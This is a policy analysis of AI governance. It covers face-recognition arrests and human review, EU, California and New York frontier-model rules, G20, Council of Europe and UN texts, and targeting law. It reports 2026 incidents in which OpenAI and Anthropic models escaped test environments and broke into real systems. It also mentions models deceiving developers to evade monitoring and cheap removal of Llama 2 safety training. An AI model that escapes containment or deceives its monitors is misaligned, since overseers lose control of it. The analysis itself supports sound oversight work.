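The wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps is unusually well documented because the police chief explained it in public. Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was babysitting in July 2025 when officers arrested her on charges of committing bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) draws on her $10 million lawsuit, which describes months in jail and a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her bank records placed her in Tennessee, and she was released on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. Part of her detention in Tennessee coincided with proceedings over unrelated probation violations, so the alleged facial recognition match may not explain all of her time in jail.

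Fargo's police chief told reporters that a neighbouring police department had run the photograph on the suspect's fake ID through its own software (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that it had also submitted the surveillance pictures. A fake ID can carry anyone's face, so the software may have correctly identified the woman in the photograph even though she was not the woman in the bank. A phone call to Lipps's bank would have helped her, whereas a stricter accuracy standard for face recognition would not have.

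*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 publicly known American cases, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) puts the total at 15 by June. These are minimum figures because police don't always disclose that they used face recognition software, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran. The cases do show repeated police failures after the software returned a match. Detectives ignored an eight-inch difference in height, a suspect's full tattoo sleeves and, in four cases, the possibility that the person had been in another city or state.

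### How often do people overrule the machine?

Nearly every rule described here relies on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Researchers have studied several government systems to measure how often reviewers depart from the system's output.

| System | How often reviewers departed from the output |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition trials, London police, 2016–2019 | 16 of 42 matches |
| VioGén, Spanish police software that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence | About 5% of ratings |
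| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland, 2014–2019 | Fewer than 1% of profiles |
| Child protection scores, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | About a third of scores |

A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If software flags 1,000 people and 100 of the flags are wrong, reviewers who overrule 5% of the flags can clear at most 50 of the wrongly flagged people, and only about 5 if they choose at random. A low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because careful reviewers would also rarely overrule an accurate system.

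Officers in London accepted many false matches, although the figures there look better. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex recorded that officers stopped 22 people after accepting a match, and 14 of them were the wrong person. Even if all 16 matches that officers rejected were false, they caught only 16 of 30 false matches. Face recognition software has improved a great deal since then and makes fewer mistakes, but this doesn't mean that officers are better at spotting those that remain.

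People who check facial recognition matches have a difficult job because the software looks for the most similar face in a database, so its false matches tend to look like the suspect. The ACLU of Maryland found that a detective had "confirmed" the match to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail, by comparing the two photographs himself. Yu and Wessler report at least seven other arrests that followed line-ups in which a witness picked out the face the software had found. Such checks fail in the same cases as the software because the resemblance misleads both.

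Evidence from Allegheny County is more encouraging. For a time, a technical fault showed call screeners the wrong risk scores for some families. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had also read the allegations and could look up the family's history, so they could weigh the score against other information. Experiments with Dutch civil servants likewise found no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

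Office procedures can still discourage officials from disagreeing with a tool's recommendation. British immigration officials using one case-sorting tool had to write an explanation if they rejected its recommendation, but not if they accepted it. EU law makes token human review riskier for agencies. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

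A reviewer therefore needs evidence that didn't come from the software, and a few American rules now require it. A legal settlement bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar protection into law. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that Fargo's new directive requires a commander's approval for each search and allows only state or federal systems. The directive could not have stopped the neighbouring department from running the search that led to Lipps, but it would have barred Fargo's detectives from using the result. None of its five rules specifies what else a detective must find out before asking for a warrant.

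## Which rules cover AI models that could cause mass harm?

Rules on police and benefits software depend on what the software is for, but a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has no single purpose. The same model can fill in a tax return, write software, explain how a virus spreads and search a company's network for weaknesses. If the law regulates only individual uses, nobody has to find out whether the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

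Product law also tends to apply only once a product is sold, which is late for these models. Developers run their strongest models on their own computers before any customer can use them, and in 2026 several models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A thief could also copy a model before its release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never get them back.

The EU, California and New York have written rules for developers of AI models that could cause mass harm, regardless of how the models are used. Most of these rules require developers to assess and disclose dangers. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

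### Thresholds in computing power

All three laws pick out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

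Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Those figures give roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, which is almost four times the EU threshold but about 38% of the American one.

Compute is a convenient but crude measure. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters warn that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers published its weights in 2025, took only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The European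 Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of models above it, but only if it is a general-purpose model, which a DNA model may not be.

Under the state laws, the main duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a model above the threshold and avoid most of those duties.

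### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities of AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's duties for companies whose models pose such risks. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

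These duties began on August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not these. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists, while Meta refused to sign. Before releasing a model, a signatory works through these steps:

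1. List the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
2. Test the model at least as hard as a capable attacker would, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. Compare the results with risk levels that the company defined in advance, leaving a safety margin.
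4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.
5. Give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

Unlike most AI rules, the Code lists irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic. The fourth step applies to development as well as release, so signatories have promised to stop developing a model if it becomes too dangerous during training.

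The Code's weakness is that the company sets the risk levels and decides whether it has stayed within them. The Code gives no figure comparable to aviation's one in a billion. The company doesn't have to send the AI Office its report until the day of release, and the Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A model can count as safe partly because it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided nothing else suggests it is dangerous.

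The outside check therefore depends heavily on the AI Office. The Next Web reported that when the new powers took effect, the unit using them had 36 people. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit alone.

It is unclear how far the Act covers internal use. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code covers the model's whole life. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that plans to release a model has to start complying beforehand, but one that keeps a model in-house indefinitely may have no duties, however capable the model is.

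A company with military or intelligence customers still has these duties, but the Code lets it redact parts of its report to the AI Office if national security law requires it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is more specific about harm. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

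California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also post a transparency report before releasing a new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the model does not have to pass any test. California is clearer than the EU about internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months.

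Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
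- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

Only the last type of incident must be reported before anyone is hurt, and it covers only deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If someone stole a model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it until the theft led to an injury, however dangerous the model.

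New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the bill with text from California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, but the final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the New York and California laws.

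| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Harm in view | Serious harm that can spread widely | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Close to California's |
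| Use inside the company | Disputed if the model is never released | Regular risk summaries to the state | Close to California's |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Government exception | Purely military or national security systems | Lawful federal activity, and federal contracts that conflict with the law | Close to California's |

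A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, but California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. California's SB 53 also fines only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

A company covered by SB 53 remains covered when it sells to the Pentagon. Under the law's federal exceptions, harm from a lawful federal operation is not a catastrophic risk, however many people die, and a federal contract prevails if its terms directly conflict with the state's requirements.

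### Has Washington displaced the state laws?

Federal action has not displaced either law so far. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to the privacy association IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on what courts decide and whether states give in to the pressure.

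Congress could override the state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that goes further. It would override state AI laws and, in exchange, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This could be a good trade for preventing irreversible harm, because neither state law lets anyone stop a release, but it would be a bad one if Congress dropped the blocking power during negotiations and kept the override.

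Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterm elections but think a federal standard could follow.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any of these laws took effect. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In these frameworks, companies usually promise that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, for instance at helping a novice make a biological weapon, they will apply stronger safeguards before releasing the model or continuing to develop it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template that follows the EU Code.

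A company can drop a purely voluntary promise whenever it wants, and such promises are weakest when competition makes them hard to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It reasoned that one careful company would achieve little by stopping while others carried on, which may well be true.

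The new laws penalize developers that violate their frameworks but place much lighter burdens on those that change them. California can fine a large developer for violating its published framework. However, the developer complies if it first weakens the framework to allow the same conduct and publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU Code, a signatory must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The Code also requires the framework to match the state of the art, so the AI Office has grounds to object if a signatory weakens it. Neither system requires advance approval for changes.

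### Publishing the weights

A company that offers a model through its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing.

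Publishing a model lets outside researchers study it closely, lets hospitals run it without sending patients' records to another company, and makes small firms less dependent on a few suppliers. For most models, these benefits easily outweigh the risks. The decision is harder when a model is close to the point where it could give serious help with a pathogen, because a mistake is permanent. A developer that first offers such a model through a server can learn from how people misuse it and still publish it later.

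No rule in the EU, California or New York prohibits publishing a model's weights as such. The EU excuses many open models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Signatories of the Code must choose safeguards that suit the way they distribute the model and withstand attempts to remove them. Such resistance is very hard to show for published weights. The Code mentions delaying publication as one possible safeguard. It also lists withdrawal and recall among a company's responses to unacceptable risk, but for a published model these would do little more than stop new downloads from the company's site.

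An open release can also weaken the Code's security rules. Signatories need not protect a model against theft if a more capable model can be downloaded. This exemption is sensible for a single company, since a thief would gain little, but it allows one developer's decision to publish a model to lower the required protection for every weaker one.

### Screening DNA orders

A person who gets dangerous instructions from a model still has to carry them out, which for many viruses means obtaining DNA. Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that synthesise it. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works regardless of which model the customer used, including one with published weights and no safeguards.

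Screening of DNA orders has been mostly voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who account for about 80% of the world's capacity, have agreed to screen, but an attacker can choose a supplier outside the group. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers or the DNA companies. A May 2025 presidential order called for a replacement within 90 days, and officials missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a biotechnology law.

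AI can weaken this barrier too. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes using AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that their sequences looked unfamiliar while their structures stayed similar. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The remaining 3% matters because an attacker can submit many designs and needs only one to get through.

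### Which law required disclosure in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

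California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other ground for reporting is that the model deceived its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The OpenAI case is less clear, because a model that breaks out of a test might deceive the monitoring system in the process. New York's law was not yet in force, and its shorter deadline would have made no difference if the incidents fell outside the definition of a reportable incident.

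Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI's report to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights, but it does not mention hacking. The Code explicitly covers hacking and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to report one even if the Act did not require it.

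The research exemption is the larger obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think it puts testing outside the Act. On that reading, whether the Act covers a test depends largely on whether the model is already on the market. OpenAI's test involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. It would be harder to apply the Act to an escape by an unreleased model alone, although such a model may well be more dangerous.

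Older laws fill little of this gap. American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission, but a company that believed its model was attacking a simulation probably lacked that intention. European data protection law can require an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, but that duty would usually fall on the organisation whose data the model reached.

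Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before announcing them. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can be fined for incorrect answers even if the original incident was not reportable. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

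### Could anyone have ordered a halt?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access. No law clearly required OpenAI to pause. The closest thing to a requirement was the commitment in the Code to continue development only while the risks are acceptable, and OpenAI decides whether they are acceptable.

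Nine days earlier, a Commission spokesman had described stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those powers apply to models on the market, so it cannot recall a research model that has never left the laboratory. The Commission can, however, demand measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it might argue that these include a pause in training. OpenAI could answer that the research exemption applies, and no court has ruled on this.

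California's authorities have even less power over training. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines when developers file reports late, make false statements or fail to follow their own frameworks. It doesn't let the state suspend a model, whereas California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a driverless car's permit. If OpenAI had kept training in September, California could have fined it for doing so only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to stop.

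## What do the G20, the Council of Europe and the UN commit states to?

A model trained in California can help someone do harm in any country, but neither California nor the EU can legislate for the rest of the world. So states have also negotiated AI texts with one another. The G20's declarations are a main target of critics who say AI governance is commercial, and the critics are right about them, because the declarations' AI passages never mention weapons. The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves out national defence, and the UN discusses civilian and military AI separately.

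### The G20 from 2019 to Johannesburg

The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. In June 2019, its ministers took their AI principles almost word for word from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted a month earlier. G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka and called them non-binding.

Under the G20's AI principles, organisations that build or run AI should support inclusive growth, respect human rights, be transparent, keep their systems safe and answer for the results. The closest the principles come to addressing irreversible harm is the safety principle, under which systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The text doesn't exempt armed forces, so read literally it also applies to missile-defence software. But it gives no way to tell which risks are unreasonable. In 2024 the OECD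 added to its own version that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, but the G20's version still dates from 2019 and lacks this addition.

At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders listed subjects that responsible AI "must" address, including safety, human rights and appropriate human oversight. At Rio de Janeiro in 2024, they wrote mostly about workers and the digital divide between countries. In Johannesburg on November 22, 2025, the G20 (2025) repeated the New Delhi list almost unchanged, adding data governance. The leaders dropped their New Delhi promise of further discussions on the international governance of AI and instead promised further discussions to "unlock the full potential of AI".

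The AI section of the Johannesburg declaration has four paragraphs and doesn't name any sector in which people use AI. It doesn't mention weapons, aircraft, hospitals, police or irreversible harm. It presents AI as a means to sustainable development, and its most concrete items are a UNESCO facility that helps countries write AI policies and a voluntary programme to bring computing power, training and data to Africa. Outside that section, the declaration supports using AI in finance and reducing the risks.

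Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders commit themselves to international humanitarian law and condemn "all attacks against civilians and infrastructure". That includes attacks planned with AI, though the leaders don't connect the condemnation to AI. The United States boycotted the summit, and Argentina declined to endorse the text.

### The 2026 texts under the US presidency

The US took over the G20 presidency for 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the White House planned to press members not to create new institutions for overseeing AI, while Canada wanted to balance innovation against public trust and safety. Ministers reached agreement on September 2, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

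G20 ministers (2026) call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, while leaving room for international discussion. They are more specific about uses than G20 leaders were in Johannesburg, recommending AI for health care, education, transport, disaster and emergency management, and public administration. Failures in some of these uses can kill people. The ministers ask governments to run pilots and measure the results before expanding them, which could expose a faulty ambulance-dispatch tool early. They set no minimum standard for any of these uses and don't mention military AI.

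The G20 also agreed on a longer list of recommendations. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) recommends that governments apply existing sector laws first and write new rules only for what those laws can't handle. This is sensible advice for aircraft, which are already strictly regulated, but for drinking water in the US it helps only if someone acknowledges the gap in existing law.

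Under the principles, governments should also consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". The principles contain no similar provision on the value of waiting when a mistake would be permanent, but they encourage supervised trials, which are a good way to gather evidence first.

None of this comes from the G20 leaders, who meet in Miami on December 14 and 15 (Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026)). On December 4, a Russian ambassador said negotiators still disagreed over parts of the draft declaration (РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026)).

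### Is it fair to expect the G20 to cover weapons?

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. Its leaders stated in New Delhi that it is not the platform for resolving geopolitical and security issues. It works by consensus among governments that back opposite sides in current wars, and it can't compel anyone. Its silence on military AI is therefore poor evidence that its members have no rules for it.

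I find this reply mostly convincing, but the G20 leaders do write about war when they can agree. Their New Delhi declaration called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. They could have added a non-binding sentence on AI in weapons.

The declarations don't bind anyone on commercial uses either, so they fail the coverage test's second question for a bank as well as for an army. Saying that they concentrate on commercial uses overstates their effect, because a company could ignore all of them without breaking a rule.

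### The first binding treaty on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. On September 5, 2024, it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It obliges states to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The extent of this obligation depends on who uses the AI and why.

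| Use of AI | What the treaty asks of the state |
|---|---|
| By a public authority, or a company acting for one | Apply the treaty's principles and duties |
| By a company acting for itself | Apply them, or take "other appropriate measures" |
| In research, before a system is available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| To protect national security | The state may leave the treaty aside, but must respect international law and democratic institutions |
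| In matters relating to national defence | Nothing |

The second row, on private companies, was a compromise. States must address the risks from these companies, but in its explanatory report the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that voluntary measures may be enough. Each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's full principles to companies or take other measures. Norway has promised to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

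The research exemption would not apply to a test that could interfere with people's privacy, such as one in which a model breaks into a real company's computers, as happened several times in 2026. The duty would still fall on the state and not directly on the developer.

### National security and national defence

Of the two exclusions, only the one for national security is optional, so a state can still apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers dual-use systems so far as their intended purpose is something other than national security. It also covers ordinary policing, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

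Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". Before the text was final, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, had argued that other human rights treaties, by contrast, let states restrict rights for national security only by clear law and only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate (ECNL, 2023).

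The drafters could answer that those conditions still apply, because the clause requires states to respect international human rights law. But a state is still exempt from the treaty's own requirements for risk assessment, documentation, testing and independent oversight. That is a large loss for irreversible uses, because human rights courts mostly hear cases after someone has been harmed, while these requirements could take effect earlier.

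The defence exclusion has no conditions. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's work. That is a better reason than most exclusions have, but a later ruling weakens it. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Council's main human rights treaty, ruled that Britain should have properly investigated the deaths of Iraqi civilians in operations by its soldiers in Basra. So a Council of Europe treaty can apply to armed forces. A treaty that set testing duties for weapons would have been a bigger step, and some of the negotiating states might well have refused it.

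The treaty's exclusion may also be wider than the AI Act's, because it applies to all "matters relating to national defence" and omits the Act's word "exclusively". A government could argue that the treaty doesn't cover an army's flood-relief planning tool, which the Act does cover.

### What the treaty would add

Within its scope, the treaty requires states to have measures for identifying and reducing risks, scaled to how severe and how likely the harm is. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before a system's first use and again after significant changes. States must also set up independent oversight with adequate powers and resources, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

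The treaty repeatedly uses the phrase "where appropriate", and states may meet many duties by keeping their existing laws. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL whom SecurityWeek quoted, doubts anyone can enforce the obligations because they are so broad and "fraught with caveats". The treaty creates no court or fines. States have two years after joining to report on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation.

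The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. By October 23, 2026, it had 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Japan and Canada, but only one had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). That was the EU, which ratified it on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. Its 27 countries are all members, but under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) only the Union itself should join, so the three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Under the decision, the 27 countries could be invited to join later if the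 Union doesn't get 27 votes in the treaty's governing body, but that body will set its voting rules only once the treaty is in force. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect in April 2027.

Even then, the treaty would change little inside the EU. EU governments decided to carry it out exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, so the Act's exclusions and delays also limit how the EU applies the treaty. They also told the European Commission not to discuss or take any position on national security uses when the parties meet. The treaty's governing body can propose amendments, but the EU, which wants more votes there than any other party, won't raise national security uses.

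### How the UN splits the subject

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote, from a US-led draft. The resolution covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". It urges states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This request is demanding but not binding, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

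Six months later, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement. They put their plans for AI standards, training and international discussion in an annex, the Global Digital Compact, and dealt with military AI in the Pact's chapter on peace and security. In the compact, they promised to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 and restricted them to non-military matters. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

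The panel's restriction to "non-military" uses excludes less than the EU's or the Council of Europe's exclusions do. On a plain reading, software that an intelligence agency uses to rank suspects is non-military, so the panel could study it.

One practical reason for the split is that the UN already has disarmament bodies, with their own diplomats and resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. Another is that governments that guard their military secrets would probably have blocked a panel with the right to examine those secrets.

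The same model can have both civilian and military uses. If the panel finds that language models become overconfident when their data are limited, an officer who uses one to assess targets needs to know that at least as much as a doctor does. The officer can read the panel's findings, but the panel can't study how this overconfidence affects targeting, where the data are often limited and the enemy is trying to deceive the system.

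The UN text closest to the subject of irreversible use is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. It says that a human should make the final determination when a decision's effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse" or may involve life and death. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. The recommendation does not exclude military uses, and G20 leaders reaffirmed it in Rio.

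UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding, however, and the human approval it calls for is a weak safeguard, as the London face-recognition trials showed. An officer who approved a list of bombing targets after glancing at each one would satisfy the recommendation's wording.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of summits on AI. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, but not the use of AI by armed forces. In Seoul in 2024, ministers raised the concern that a model might help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, but this concern did not cover the states with the largest arsenals.

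The summits then moved away from catastrophic risk. India organised the February 2026 summit in New Delhi around seven themes, including skills, science and access to AI resources, and none of them was military.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was a partial exception. Alongside it, about 25 countries signed a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, but the declaration isn't binding and most of the governments at the summit did not sign it. The summit's main statement dealt largely with access to AI, sustainability and work. The US and the UK refused to sign that statement, and the British government complained, among other things, that it did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

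## What international law governs AI in weapons and targeting?

International humanitarian law binds every party to an armed conflict, including rebel groups, whatever technology they use. The same rules apply whether an army bombs a family because of a software error or because someone misread a map. Governments that exclude their armed forces from their AI laws often point out that this law already covers those forces. But many of its rules depend on what a commander knew and could have checked, and AI affects both.

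### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that about 175 states have joined. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Pakistan have not, but the core of the following rules also binds them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

- Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
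- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit civilian harm. They must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Suppose an army uses software to find fighters in a city of 500,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. If the program correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians, its list will contain 9,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so more than half the people on it will be civilians. To bring the civilian share down to 10%, the program could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 490. A commander who knows only the program's accuracy in tests can't tell whether a person on the list is more likely to be a fighter or a civilian.

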